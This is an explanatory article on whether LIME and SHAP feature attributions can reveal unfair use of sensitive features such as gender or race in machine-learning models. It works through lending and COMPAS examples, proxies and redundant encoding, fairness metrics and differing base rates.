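# Can LIME and SHAP Explanations Reveal Unfair Use of Sensitive Features?

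## What do LIME and SHAP show, and why are they used to look for discrimination?

LIME and SHAP are two methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Their explanations are called post-hoc because they explain a model that has already been trained. Both methods can work from the model's inputs and outputs alone, so they apply even when nobody can read its internal rules. For each prediction they explain, they give every input, or "feature", a score called an attribution, which is positive if the feature pushed the prediction up and negative if it pushed the prediction down. Both methods were developed with trust in models generally in mind, but other people soon used the scores to check whether a model makes unfair use of a sensitive feature, meaning an input such as race, gender or age that indicates membership of a protected group.

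Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans to predict the chance that an applicant will repay. The inputs are income, existing debt, years in the current job, and gender. The average applicant gets 70%. One woman gets 55%, which is below the lender's cutoff, so the lender turns her down. A compliance officer runs SHAP on her case and gets a bar chart with these values: debt −12 points, years in job −6, income +3, gender 0. Researchers have concluded from similar charts that a model treats women fairly if the bar for gender is zero, and that it discriminates if the bar is long. Whether either conclusion holds depends on what the bar measures and on what "fairly" means.

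### How LIME arrives at a score

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case, much as a curved road looks straight over a few metres.

To explain the refused applicant, LIME makes many altered copies of her application, some with a different debt, some with a different gender, some with several changes at once. It runs each copy through the lender's model and records the output. Copies that still resemble her closely get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. LIME then fits a simple linear model to these weighted results, and the coefficients of that model are the attributions. In symbols, with $f$ the lender's model, $x$ the applicant and $g$ the simple model, LIME chooses the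 $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2\;+\;\Omega(g).$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is a simplified version that records which of her original values the copy keeps. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between copy and applicant grows, and the user sets the width $\sigma$ to control how quickly it shrinks. So the first term is large when the simple model imitates the lender's model poorly near the applicant. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues implement it as a hard limit of at most $K$ features in the explanation.

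The limit of $K$ features matters when looking for discrimination. If gender does not appear in a LIME explanation, the model may not have used it, or gender may have ranked $K+1$. Ribeiro and colleagues also say that a model can be so non-linear, even close to the case being explained, that no linear explanation is faithful to it. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it alongside the scores.

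### How SHAP arrives at a score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. They need a number for what any subset of features "earns" without the rest, and for this they use

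$$v(S)=E\big[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\big],$$

the model's average output given that the features in $S$ have this applicant's values and the others are unknown. With nothing known, $v(\varnothing)$ is just the average prediction. With everything known, $v(F)$ is her own prediction. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

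The bracketed term is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ becomes known after the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average effect of revealing feature $i$ over all possible orderings.

An example with two inputs shows why SHAP averages over the order in which inputs are revealed. Suppose the average prediction is 70%. Knowing only the applicant's debt lowers it to 60%, knowing only her years in the job lowers it to 66%, and knowing both lowers it to 50%, because a short job history lowers the prediction more when combined with debt. Debt therefore lowers the prediction by 10 points if it is revealed first and by 16 if it is revealed second, so its SHAP score is the average, −13. The score for years in the job is the average of −4 and −10, which is −7. The two scores add up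 to −20, the difference between the average prediction of 70% and the applicant's 50%.

This always works out. Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy:

$$f(x)=E[f(z)]+\sum_i \phi_i .$$

SHAP's attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, a property called local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature attributions, only the Shapley formula satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions: a missing feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model raises that feature's contribution or leaves it the same. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three, which is one reason fairness researchers have often preferred SHAP.

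A SHAP score for gender needs careful reading because SHAP measures everything from the average. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. Suppose the lender's model takes 5 points off for being a woman and 40% of applicants are women. Each woman then gets −3 for gender and each man gets +2, so the 5-point penalty appears as the gap between the two scores. If an analyst averages the signed scores over all applicants to make a summary chart, the bar for gender is exactly zero, even though the model marks down every woman. Careful users average the absolute values instead, which gives 2.4 points.

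Computing $v(S)$ also requires choosing how to fill in the unknown features. Conditional SHAP fills them in from their distribution given the known features. Interventional SHAP ignores any correlation between the known and unknown features when filling them in. Some papers, including *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020), call this variant marginal. When gender correlates with other inputs, the two variants can give gender different scores for the same model and applicant.

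### What "unfair use" can mean

A claim that the lender's model uses gender unfairly could be about three different things, and the evidence for each looks different.

Use of a sensitive feature could mean direct use, where changing "woman" to "man" on an application changes the model's output even though every other entry stays the same. In symbols, $f(x,a)\neq f(x,a')$, where $f$ is the model, $a$ and $a'$ are two values of the sensitive feature, and $x$ is everything else.

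Unfair use could mean indirect use through a proxy, an input statistically associated with the sensitive feature. If women in the lender's data have taken career breaks more often than men, years in the current job is a proxy for gender. The model may then rely on job history partly because of what it reveals about gender. Changing "woman" to "man" on the form would not reveal this indirect use.

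Discrimination could also mean a gap between groups, such as a lender approving 60% of men and 45% of women. This definition concerns the lender's decisions, regardless of which inputs the model uses.

Statisticians have several ways of measuring a group gap. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ stand for approval, $Y=1$ for an applicant who does repay, and $A$ for the group. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

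$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=b).$$

Equalized odds allows the approval rates to differ, provided that the model treats people with the same true outcome alike:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y,A=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

Equalized odds requires the true positive rates to match (good payers are approved equally often in both groups) and the false positive rates to match (bad payers are approved equally often). Equal opportunity requires only the match for good payers. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, treats a selection rate for a disadvantaged group below 80% of the favoured group's as a warning sign. The lender's ratio is 45/60, or 75%, so it fails. These criteria often conflict, as *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) notes, and choosing among them takes knowledge of the context.

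Anti-discrimination law makes a similar distinction. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi et al., 2025) matches direct discrimination to the legal term disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination to disparate impact, where a protected group fares worse even though the decision doesn't explicitly use group membership. In the United States, disparate impact has lost much of its federal backing. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, in line with other federal agencies, as *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported. In October, two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*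 (Rouzer, 2026). A US lender may therefore face more pressure from federal agencies over using a sensitive feature directly than over a gap in approvals, and an attribution chart with a near-zero bar for gender looks like good evidence that its model doesn't use gender directly.

By itself, though, a flat bar is at most evidence about whether the model uses the sensitive feature directly. Any conclusion about indirect use, or about the 15-point gap in approvals, needs a further argument.

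### Why anyone would look at attributions instead of outcomes

There is a case for using LIME and SHAP to look for discrimination, because common fairness metrics don't show how a model makes its decisions. Demographic parity, equalized odds and the four-fifths ratio can be calculated from a table of decisions, repayments and groups, without examining the model. Two lenders can have the same 15-point gap between men and women for different reasons. One lender's model may subtract points for being a woman, while the other's weighs debt heavily and the women who apply have more debt than the men. The table looks identical in both cases, but the remedies are different, and most people would say the wrong is different too.

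A model can also achieve good outcome statistics for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training, which would tempt most people to trust it. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, an accident of how the messages were formatted. No accuracy figure would have revealed this. Since LIME did, it is reasonable to hope that an explanation can also reveal when a model relies on race.

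Some people also object to the use of certain features whatever the consequences. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues based a definition of procedural fairness (the fairness of the process rather than its results) on that attitude. According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), they counted how many people consider a feature fair to use in three situations: when they know nothing about its effects, when it makes the model more accurate, and when it widens a disparity between groups. If someone believes that gender has no place in a loan decision, only evidence about the model's inputs can address their objection, whatever the approval rates are.

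Many financial firms also already use explainability tools. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI applied some explainability method. Feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%) were the most popular. The survey did not establish that firms use these methods to check for discrimination, but a compliance officer at such a firm would have explanations readily available.

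### Who draws the conclusion

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews articles that connect explanations with fairness. The researchers searched for articles from 2016 onwards, narrowed 1,003 records (as of September 2022) to 122, and followed citations from those to reach 175. They identified seven recurring claims in these articles. The most general is that explanations help to achieve fairness, without specifying what kind. Three others are that explanations let people report on formal fairness criteria such as demographic parity, find the sources of violations, and fix them. The last three are that explanations inform people's judgments of a system's fairness, make the system seem fairer to them, and help them put their own idea of fairness into practice.

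The compliance officer relies on the claim about reporting. Deck and colleagues found that a large share of the articles address this claim, often calling it "detecting discrimination", and that LIME and SHAP are prominent among the methods. They found that part of this work rests on fairness through unawareness, the view that a model is fair if it does not use the sensitive feature. Two systems from 2020 turn this idea into a procedure.

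The first is LimeOut, by Vaishnavi Bhargava, Miguel Couceiro and Amedeo Napoli, who then tested it more widely with Guilherme Alves. *Making ML models fairer through explanations* (Alves, Bhargava and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. LimeOut computes LIME explanations for a varied selection of cases, aggregates them, and lists the $k$ features with the largest contributions, normally ten. If at least two sensitive features are on the list, LimeOut classifies the model as unfair. It then retrains the model without each listed sensitive feature in turn, then without all of them, and averages the predictions of these versions. With two sensitive features, such as race and gender, there are three versions and each feature is still an input to one of them, so the repaired model depends less on both features but still uses them.

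LimeOut succeeded by its own standard. In a model predicting whether law students would pass the bar exam, the contribution of race fell from −3.94 to −0.90. In a German credit model, the contribution of being a foreign worker fell from 2.66 to 0.45. Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point on any dataset. Alves and colleagues also checked group metrics, even though the method was aimed at the model's decision process. These metrics mostly held steady or improved, but they did not improve for foreign workers in the German data.

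The fairness verdicts look fragile. On US mortgage data, every model passed as fair when the list held the usual ten top-ranked features, but three of the four were judged unfair when Alves and colleagues extended it to fifteen. The contributions they printed for one of the three put ethnicity ninth and race twelfth, so only the longer list included the two sensitive features that the rule requires to call a model unfair. (Two variables for applicants over 62 were in the top ten all along, but Alves and colleagues had not counted age as a sensitive feature for this dataset.) On Taiwanese credit card data, a model failed because marital status came second and sex tenth, even though sex contributed only 0.0007, about a twentieth as much as marital status. The rule counts the sensitive features in the list, regardless of the size of their contributions. For the models that LimeOut flagged on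 these two datasets, most of the group metrics had indicated fairly even treatment before any repair.

Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, used SHAP and made stronger claims about what the scores mean. They tried to translate the standard group criteria into statements about attributions. They argued that demographic parity requires the sensitive feature to contribute nothing to the prediction in either direction, and they took this to be equivalent to its SHAP value having a "negligible magnitude". An average absolute value well above zero would then indicate a violation. For equal opportunity, they compared the distribution of SHAP values for race between racial groups, among people with the good outcome only, and for equalized odds they did the same for both outcomes.

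Jain and colleagues tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They had no access to the tool, so they trained a stand-in model to reproduce its low-risk ratings and ran SHAP on that model. As a baseline, they randomly shuffled race among the defendants. The mean absolute SHAP value was 0.05 for real race and 0.01 for shuffled race. With real race, being white pushed the model towards a low-risk rating and being African American pushed it away from one. Among people who did not reoffend, the distance between the two groups' SHAP distributions was 0.100 for real race and 0.012 for shuffled race.

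The shuffling is a good control, and it makes the 0.05 hard to dismiss as noise. But the number describes the stand-in, which has race as an input because Jain and colleagues included it, so it cannot show whether COMPAS uses race directly. Low importance for race is also not equivalent to demographic parity, which is a condition on the whole score. By local accuracy, that score is a sum in which race is one term. A small term for race does not show what the other terms add up to in each group, and the detection procedure never compares the groups' rates of favourable ratings. Deck and colleagues call this reading of low importance a mistake. They argue that low importance is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness, because other features can carry the same information and because groups can differ in their base rates, the share of each group that has the predicted outcome.

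Doubts about the practice appeared in the same year, when Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou of the credit bureau Experian wrote in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (2020) that SHAP values "do not address the problem of fairness directly". They then used SHAP values to build a new definition of fairness and tested it on real credit-scoring data. Later work has mostly dropped the claim of equivalence but still uses the attributions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews a metric by Wang, Huang and Yao that compares the full set of attributions for similar people from different groups. Wang, Huang and Yao treat the result as a measure of procedural fairness only, and they found on eight datasets that a model can be fair in process and unfair in outcome, or the reverse. According to *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*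 (2026), most such methods are still diagnostic, meaning that they examine a finished model for disparities but don't change how it is trained.

LimeOut and Jain and colleagues' procedure both infer that a model is fair if the sensitive feature has a low attribution and unfair if it has a high one. Either inference can fail without the other. A model that gives gender no weight but still rejects far more creditworthy women than creditworthy men would refute the first inference. A model that uses gender to treat women more accurately would cast doubt on the second.

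## Why can a model that ignores the sensitive feature still disadvantage a group?

A model can ignore the sensitive feature and still disadvantage a group if other inputs carry the same information. Suppose a lender receives the same number of applications from group A and group B. The application form records each person's group and whether their postcode is in the north or the south of the city. In group A, 90% of applicants live in the north, compared with 10% in group B. The lender's model approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south.

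This model does not use group directly. Changing "A" to "B" on an application never changes the output, so interventional SHAP gives group an attribution of exactly zero for every applicant, and LIME's coefficient for group is zero or very close to it. SHAP attributes everything to postcode. Since the model approves half of all applicants, postcode gets +50 points for each northerner and −50 for each southerner.

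Yet the model approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The ratio of these rates is 11%, far below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. If postcode is unrelated to repayment within each group, the model also approves 90% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 10% of those in group B. It therefore fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, even though the attribution for group is about zero. A low attribution for group doesn't show that the model is fair.

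### Redundant encoding

Computer scientists described this problem before LIME and SHAP existed. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) studied decision rules extracted from past records. It showed that the rules can still discriminate after every discriminatory attribute is removed, when background knowledge such as census data links the remaining attributes to a group.

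*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) gives an invented example of credit records from New York that don't mention race. Across the city, 25% of people have a bad credit rating, but in ZIP code 10451, 95% do. Census data show that 80% of the people in that neighbourhood are black. Among 100 residents, then, 80 are black and only 5 have a good rating. Even if all 5 are black, 75 of the 80 black residents have a bad rating. That is 94%, or at least 3.7 times the rate for the city, and it can be calculated without knowing any individual's race.

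*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists "redundant encoding" among the practices that a definition of fairness should rule out. They describe it as replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is "in practice, essentially equivalent". Their example is a gay man's Facebook profile. Deleting the fields for his sex and the sex he is interested in almost certainly doesn't hide that he is gay, because an earlier study had found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends predict whether he is. They add that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about it. Five years before LIME, they also remarked that explaining decisions is difficult and that redundant encodings make it harder.

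The objection was standard by 2016. In a single sentence of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro dismissed fairness through unawareness as ineffective for this reason. Balkir and colleagues, in a 2022 survey that Deck and colleagues quote, suspected that the objection also applies to models that receive the sensitive feature but ignore it, as the lender's model does.

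### Many weak proxies

In the postcode example, a careful compliance officer might still catch the problem, because the bar for postcode is very long and most people know that postcodes can stand in for race. Redundant encoding is harder to notice when information about the sensitive feature is spread over many inputs.

Suppose the lender has 21 yes-or-no features instead of a postcode. Each one is "yes" for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the features are independent within each group. Any single feature predicts group membership poorly. Guessing "A" for every yes and "B" for every no is right 60% of the time, and the feature's correlation with group is only 0.2.

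If we count the yeses and guess "A" when there are at least 11, this majority vote is right about 83% of the time. With 101 such features, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. Accuracy improves because the distance between the group averages grows in proportion to the number of features, while the spread within each group grows only with the square root of that number. With 21 features, members of group A average 12.6 yeses and members of group B average 8.4, a difference of about 1.9 standard deviations. With 101 features, the averages are 60.6 and 40.4, a difference of about 4.1 standard deviations.

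If the lender's model approves everyone with at least 11 yeses, it approves 83% of group A and 17% of group B. The explanations still look harmless. An applicant with 21 yeses has a prediction 50 points above the average, and SHAP divides those points equally, so each of the 21 features gets about 2.4 points and group gets zero. No single feature has a correlation with group above 0.2, and deleting any one of them barely helps, since the other 20 still identify the group about 81% of the time.

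The vote's accuracy depends heavily on the features being independent. If the 21 features were copies of one another, the vote would be right only 60% of the time, however many copies there were. Real features fall somewhere between independent and identical, and Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, measured where they fall in one large dataset. They used the health records of about 5.2 million American patients who had reported their own race. They started with a standard method that estimates race from a person's name and address, then added more than 1,000 features, including insurance plans, allergies, diagnoses and vital signs. The extra features revealed little about race that name and address had not already revealed, and the predictions still contained substantial errors.

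That finding counts against the idea that any sufficiently large dataset reveals everyone's race. But studies that Cheng and colleagues cite show that it doesn't generalise to all data. Models that predicted race from X-ray images reached AUC scores of 0.91 to 0.99. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models using clinical notes reached 0.83 in distinguishing black from white patients, while more than 40 physicians could not tell from the same notes. In mortgage data from Boston, the ordinary inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than ZIP codes did, so a lender that removed only the ZIP code would have kept the better predictors of race.

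A proxy can also harm a group without reliably identifying its members. A lender that approved people on just one of the 60/40 features would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 67%, which fails the four-fifths rule. So Cheng and colleagues' result shows a limit on how well a model can reconstruct race from health records, but it gives no reason to treat a flat bar for race as evidence that the model is fair.

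### When does relying on a proxy count as indirect use?

Almost any useful input is associated with some protected group, and a lender can't be expected to discard them all. Income, for example, differs between men and women, but it also affects whether people can repay. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, observed that criteria relevant to a decision may "also happen to serve as reliable proxies for class membership". Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, quote that passage and argue that most legal writing on the subject fails to distinguish two situations. An input may predict the outcome for reasons unrelated to the group and happen to correlate with it, or it may be useful at least partly because it reveals the group. They reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for the second situation, which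 corresponds to indirect use.

*Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives the example of a car insurer that finds that customers of a men's clothing shop make different claims from other drivers. Buying a suit doesn't affect anyone's driving, but the purchase is useful to the insurer because it indicates gender, which predicts claims.

In Prince and Schwarcz's main example, an input is a proxy for one trait but not for another. A life insurer's model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, genetic variants that raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer added each applicant's genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so the model is using membership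 as a proxy for genetic information. If the insurer added race instead, membership would predict claims just as well as before. The higher prices fall disproportionately on African Americans, but on Prince and Schwarcz's account the model isn't using membership as a proxy for race.

Their test therefore checks whether an input still predicts the outcome when the sensitive feature is held fixed. The invented numbers below show why correlations alone can't establish this. The two inputs are equally associated with group and predict repayment equally well across all applicants.

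| | Northern postcode | Steady income |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A / group B with it | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
| Repayment with it / without it, all applicants | 76% / 44% | 76% / 44% |
| Repayment with it / without it, group A only | 80% / 80% | 76% / 44% |
| Repayment with it / without it, group B only | 40% / 40% | 76% / 44% |

Within each group, postcode makes no difference to repayment. It predicts repayment overall only because northerners mostly belong to group A, whose members repay more often for reasons the lender hasn't recorded. A steady income makes the same difference to repayment in both groups. But a model trained on postcode alone and a model trained on income alone would produce the same predictions, 76% and 44%, and the same SHAP scores, +16 and −16. Indirect use differs from ordinary prediction in why the input predicts the outcome, but an attribution measures only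 how far the input moves the prediction.

Comparing people within groups settles these two cases because each input is purely one thing or the other. Hardt and colleagues proved that some mixed cases cannot be settled by any statistical test. In their two scenarios, group $A$ and repayment $Y$ each equal 1 or −1. In the first, repayment depends on group, and the lender sees a measure of financial activity, $X_2$, which equals $Y$ plus random noise. The most accurate score is $R=A+X_2$, so the lender adds points for belonging to the favoured group, or for something that reveals membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the second, income $X_3$ differs between the groups and repayment depends on income alone. The most accurate score is $R=X_3$, which does not include group.

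Most people would object to the first lender more than to the second. But Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that the score is spread in the same way within each group in both scenarios, and so that in both

$$P(Y=1\mid A,R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2R}}.$$

The two lenders produce identical data on groups, scores and repayments, so any test based only on these must flag both lenders or clear both. Access to the inputs hardly helps, because an input built by adding $A$ to $X_2$ would behave exactly like income in the data. Telling the lenders apart requires knowing what the input means and what causes what. Real postcodes are probably a mixed case, since they can reflect local unemployment and house prices as well as race.

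Whether a feature counts as a proxy then depends on the definition. According to Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, the US Federal Reserve counts a feature as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its association with the group. A postcode that also captures local unemployment would not be a proxy under that definition, but it would be under Prince and Schwarcz's, which requires only that part of a feature's predictive value come from its association with the group. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, reports that lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists with little concrete guidance from regulators. Credit scores clearly differ between demographic groups, yet the industry accepts them, without using a formula to decide. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, says that there is no obvious way to decide how much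 correlation with a protected group is worrying, or how relevant an input must be to justify using it anyway. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes that lawmakers develop caps on a variable's proxy power over time, as courts and developers learn more.

Even a cap on correlation would miss some proxies. Suppose 1% of the women who apply for loans attended a women's college and no men did. With equal numbers of men and women, the correlation between this input and gender is only about 0.07. But every applicant who attended is a woman, so a flexible model could use the input to treat these women differently. For this reason, Sharma proposes testing the values of an input that reveal the most about the sensitive feature. This is one of several methods for finding proxies that go beyond overall correlation.

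Prince and Schwarcz expect machine learning to make indirect use more common without anyone intending it. If a forbidden trait predicts the outcome in a way that no permitted input captures directly, a model trained for accuracy will use whatever correlates with the trait, and banning the obvious proxies leads it to use less obvious ones. They call this inevitable, which seems too strong given how little the health records added in Cheng and colleagues' study. They also say that when the forbidden trait only stands in for something measurable, such as having finished college, giving the model that information directly reduces how much accuracy it can gain by reconstructing the trait.

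### Biographies without names or pronouns

In an early experiment, *Bias in Bios* (2019), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether removing explicit references to gender removes the gap in practice. They collected almost 400,000 short biographies from the web and trained models to predict which of 28 occupations each person had, which is roughly what a recruiting system does when it looks for job candidates. They trained the models once on the ordinary text and again after deleting first names and gendered pronouns.

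In the ordinary text, the models correctly recognised men's and women's occupations at different rates. The differences followed existing gender imbalances, with the models tending to recognise women's occupations less often than men's in fields with few women. Deleting the names and pronouns did not eliminate these gaps. The remaining words still carried information about gender, because biographies of men and women in the same job differ in other ways.

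A model makes an existing imbalance worse when it recognises members of the underrepresented group less often. Suppose 15% of surgeons are women, and a recruiting system recognises 70% of the male surgeons but only 50% of the female ones. Women would then make up about 11% of the surgeons it finds. A LIME explanation of such a system would show ordinary words, each with a small score, but no bar for "she", since that word is no longer in the text.

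The models in that study are now old, and a biography contains far more indirect clues to gender than a loan application with a dozen fields. But the same thing happens with tabular data. When *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) removed gender from a standard US census dataset, the models' accuracy and the disparity between men and women both stayed almost the same.

### Proxies compared with other problems in the data

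*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares how much unfairness proxies account for with the effects of two other commonly suspected causes, underrepresentation and label bias. Underrepresentation means that the training data contain too few members of a group. Label bias means that the recorded outcomes are wrong in a way that counts against a group, for example because doctors have underdiagnosed its illnesses.

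Ceccon and colleagues used seven datasets, one with two sensitive features. They never gave the models the sensitive feature, so every gap they found arose under unawareness. To create underrepresentation, they removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they relabelled some or all of that group's good outcomes as bad. They left the test data unchanged. The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the groups, in percentage points. The last column gives the AUC for predicting the sensitive feature from the other inputs.

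| Data and sensitive feature | No change | Group absent from training | 20% of good labels flipped | All good labels flipped | AUC for sensitive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Census income, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Local crime rates, ethnicity | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
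| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Census employment, ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Underrepresentation mattered less than is often assumed. Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight rows, and narrowed it in one. Label bias generally did far more damage, and it left the widest gaps in the four rows with the strongest proxies. In the two rows with the weakest proxies, flipping every good label in the disadvantaged group produced no statistically significant change.

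This is likely because a model can learn a prejudice against a group only if it can infer who belongs to it. When the other inputs identify women almost perfectly, the model can learn from flipped labels to predict bad outcomes for women without changing its predictions for men. When the inputs identify the group poorly, the flipped labels lower the predictions for similar people in both groups. In the census employment data, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell along with the disadvantaged group's, which kept the gap small.

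Eight rows can't prove this, since the datasets differ in many other ways. Ceccon and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the proxies within a single dataset by repeatedly removing whichever input correlated most with the sensitive feature. As the proxies became weaker, flipped labels widened the gap less. Even without flipped labels, removing only the strongest proxy for marital status from the census income data reduced the gap considerably, but doing the same with the employment data made hardly any difference.

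The amount of unfairness due to proxies therefore depends on how wrong the labels are, because proxies let a model learn whatever pattern the labels have for one group and apply it to that group. Real data seldom have every good label flipped. The 20% column is more realistic, and there the gap for gender in the census income data already rose from 8 points to 21.

Ceccon and colleagues could measure these gaps because they kept a set of unaltered labels. A lender that trains its model on loan officers' past ratings will usually test it on ratings from the same officers. If those ratings are biased against women, the model's errors will match the errors in the test data, so the measured gap may be much smaller than the real one.

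## When groups have different base rates, is using the sensitive feature unfair?

Using a sensitive feature isn't always unfair. When groups have different base rates, a lender may have to use it to approve both groups at the same rate. A model may also need the feature to account for the same test score or arrest record meaning different things in different groups. In both situations, the fairer of two models may be the one with the higher attribution for the sensitive feature.

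### A perfect predictor with a 20-point gap

Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, and that 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay a loan. The lender's model has an input that predicts repayment perfectly, so it approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. No real lender has such an input, but assuming one removes prediction errors from the example.

This model doesn't use group membership, so interventional SHAP gives group an attribution of zero. The model satisfies equalized odds, since it approves every good payer and no bad payer in either group. But it approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, so it violates demographic parity, and the ratio of those rates, 75%, fails the four-fifths rule.

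Now suppose the lender wants to approve 70% of each group. If it sees only the prediction, it can approve some share $\alpha$ of the people predicted to repay and some share $\beta$ of the people predicted to default. The two approval rates are then

$$0.8\alpha+0.2\beta\quad\text{and}\quad 0.6\alpha+0.4\beta,$$

which are equal only if $\alpha=\beta$. In other words, the lender can equalise the rates only by ignoring the prediction, for example by drawing lots. To get any benefit from the prediction, it has to treat people with the same prediction differently depending on their group, or on a proxy for it. The most accurate way to reach 70% is to refuse one in eight of the good payers in group A and approve one in four of the bad payers in group B.

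That is direct use of group, and SHAP detects it. When we explain each person's chance of approval, the SHAP value for group is between −7.5 and −10.6 points for members of A and between +6.9 and +10 points for members of B, with an average absolute value of about 8 points. Jain and colleagues treated a negligible SHAP value as equivalent to demographic parity, but here the model with a value of zero violates demographic parity and the model with an average of about 8 satisfies it.

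Real models produce graded scores instead of certainties, and a lender would equalise approvals by setting a different cutoff for each group. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) showed that the most accurate rule with equal approval rates estimates each person's probability of the good outcome from every input, including group, and then applies a separate cutoff to each group. The same is true of rules with equal false positive rates. An auditor can easily miss these cutoffs because they are applied after the score, so SHAP has to explain the final decision and not just the score.

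Equal rates across groups can do serious harm. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used survey data on 18,000 American adults to estimate who should be tested for diabetes. Earlier research suggested that testing is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%. With that cutoff, a model based on age, body mass index (BMI) and race would recommend tests for 76% of white patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. To test 85% of every group, a clinic would need a cutoff of about 1% for white patients and about 2.5% for Asian patients. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then miss a test she needs, while a white patient with a 1.2% risk would get an unnecessary one.

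Few people would want equal testing rates if they led to that result. The case for demographic parity is stronger in lending or hiring, where almost anyone would benefit from being selected and people may distrust the measured differences between groups. But if an organisation chooses parity, a high attribution for the sensitive feature may simply reflect how the organisation achieved it.

### Base rates and error rates

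Differing base rates also constrain error rates, as a dispute over COMPAS showed. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that when base rates differ, a rating that is equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates.

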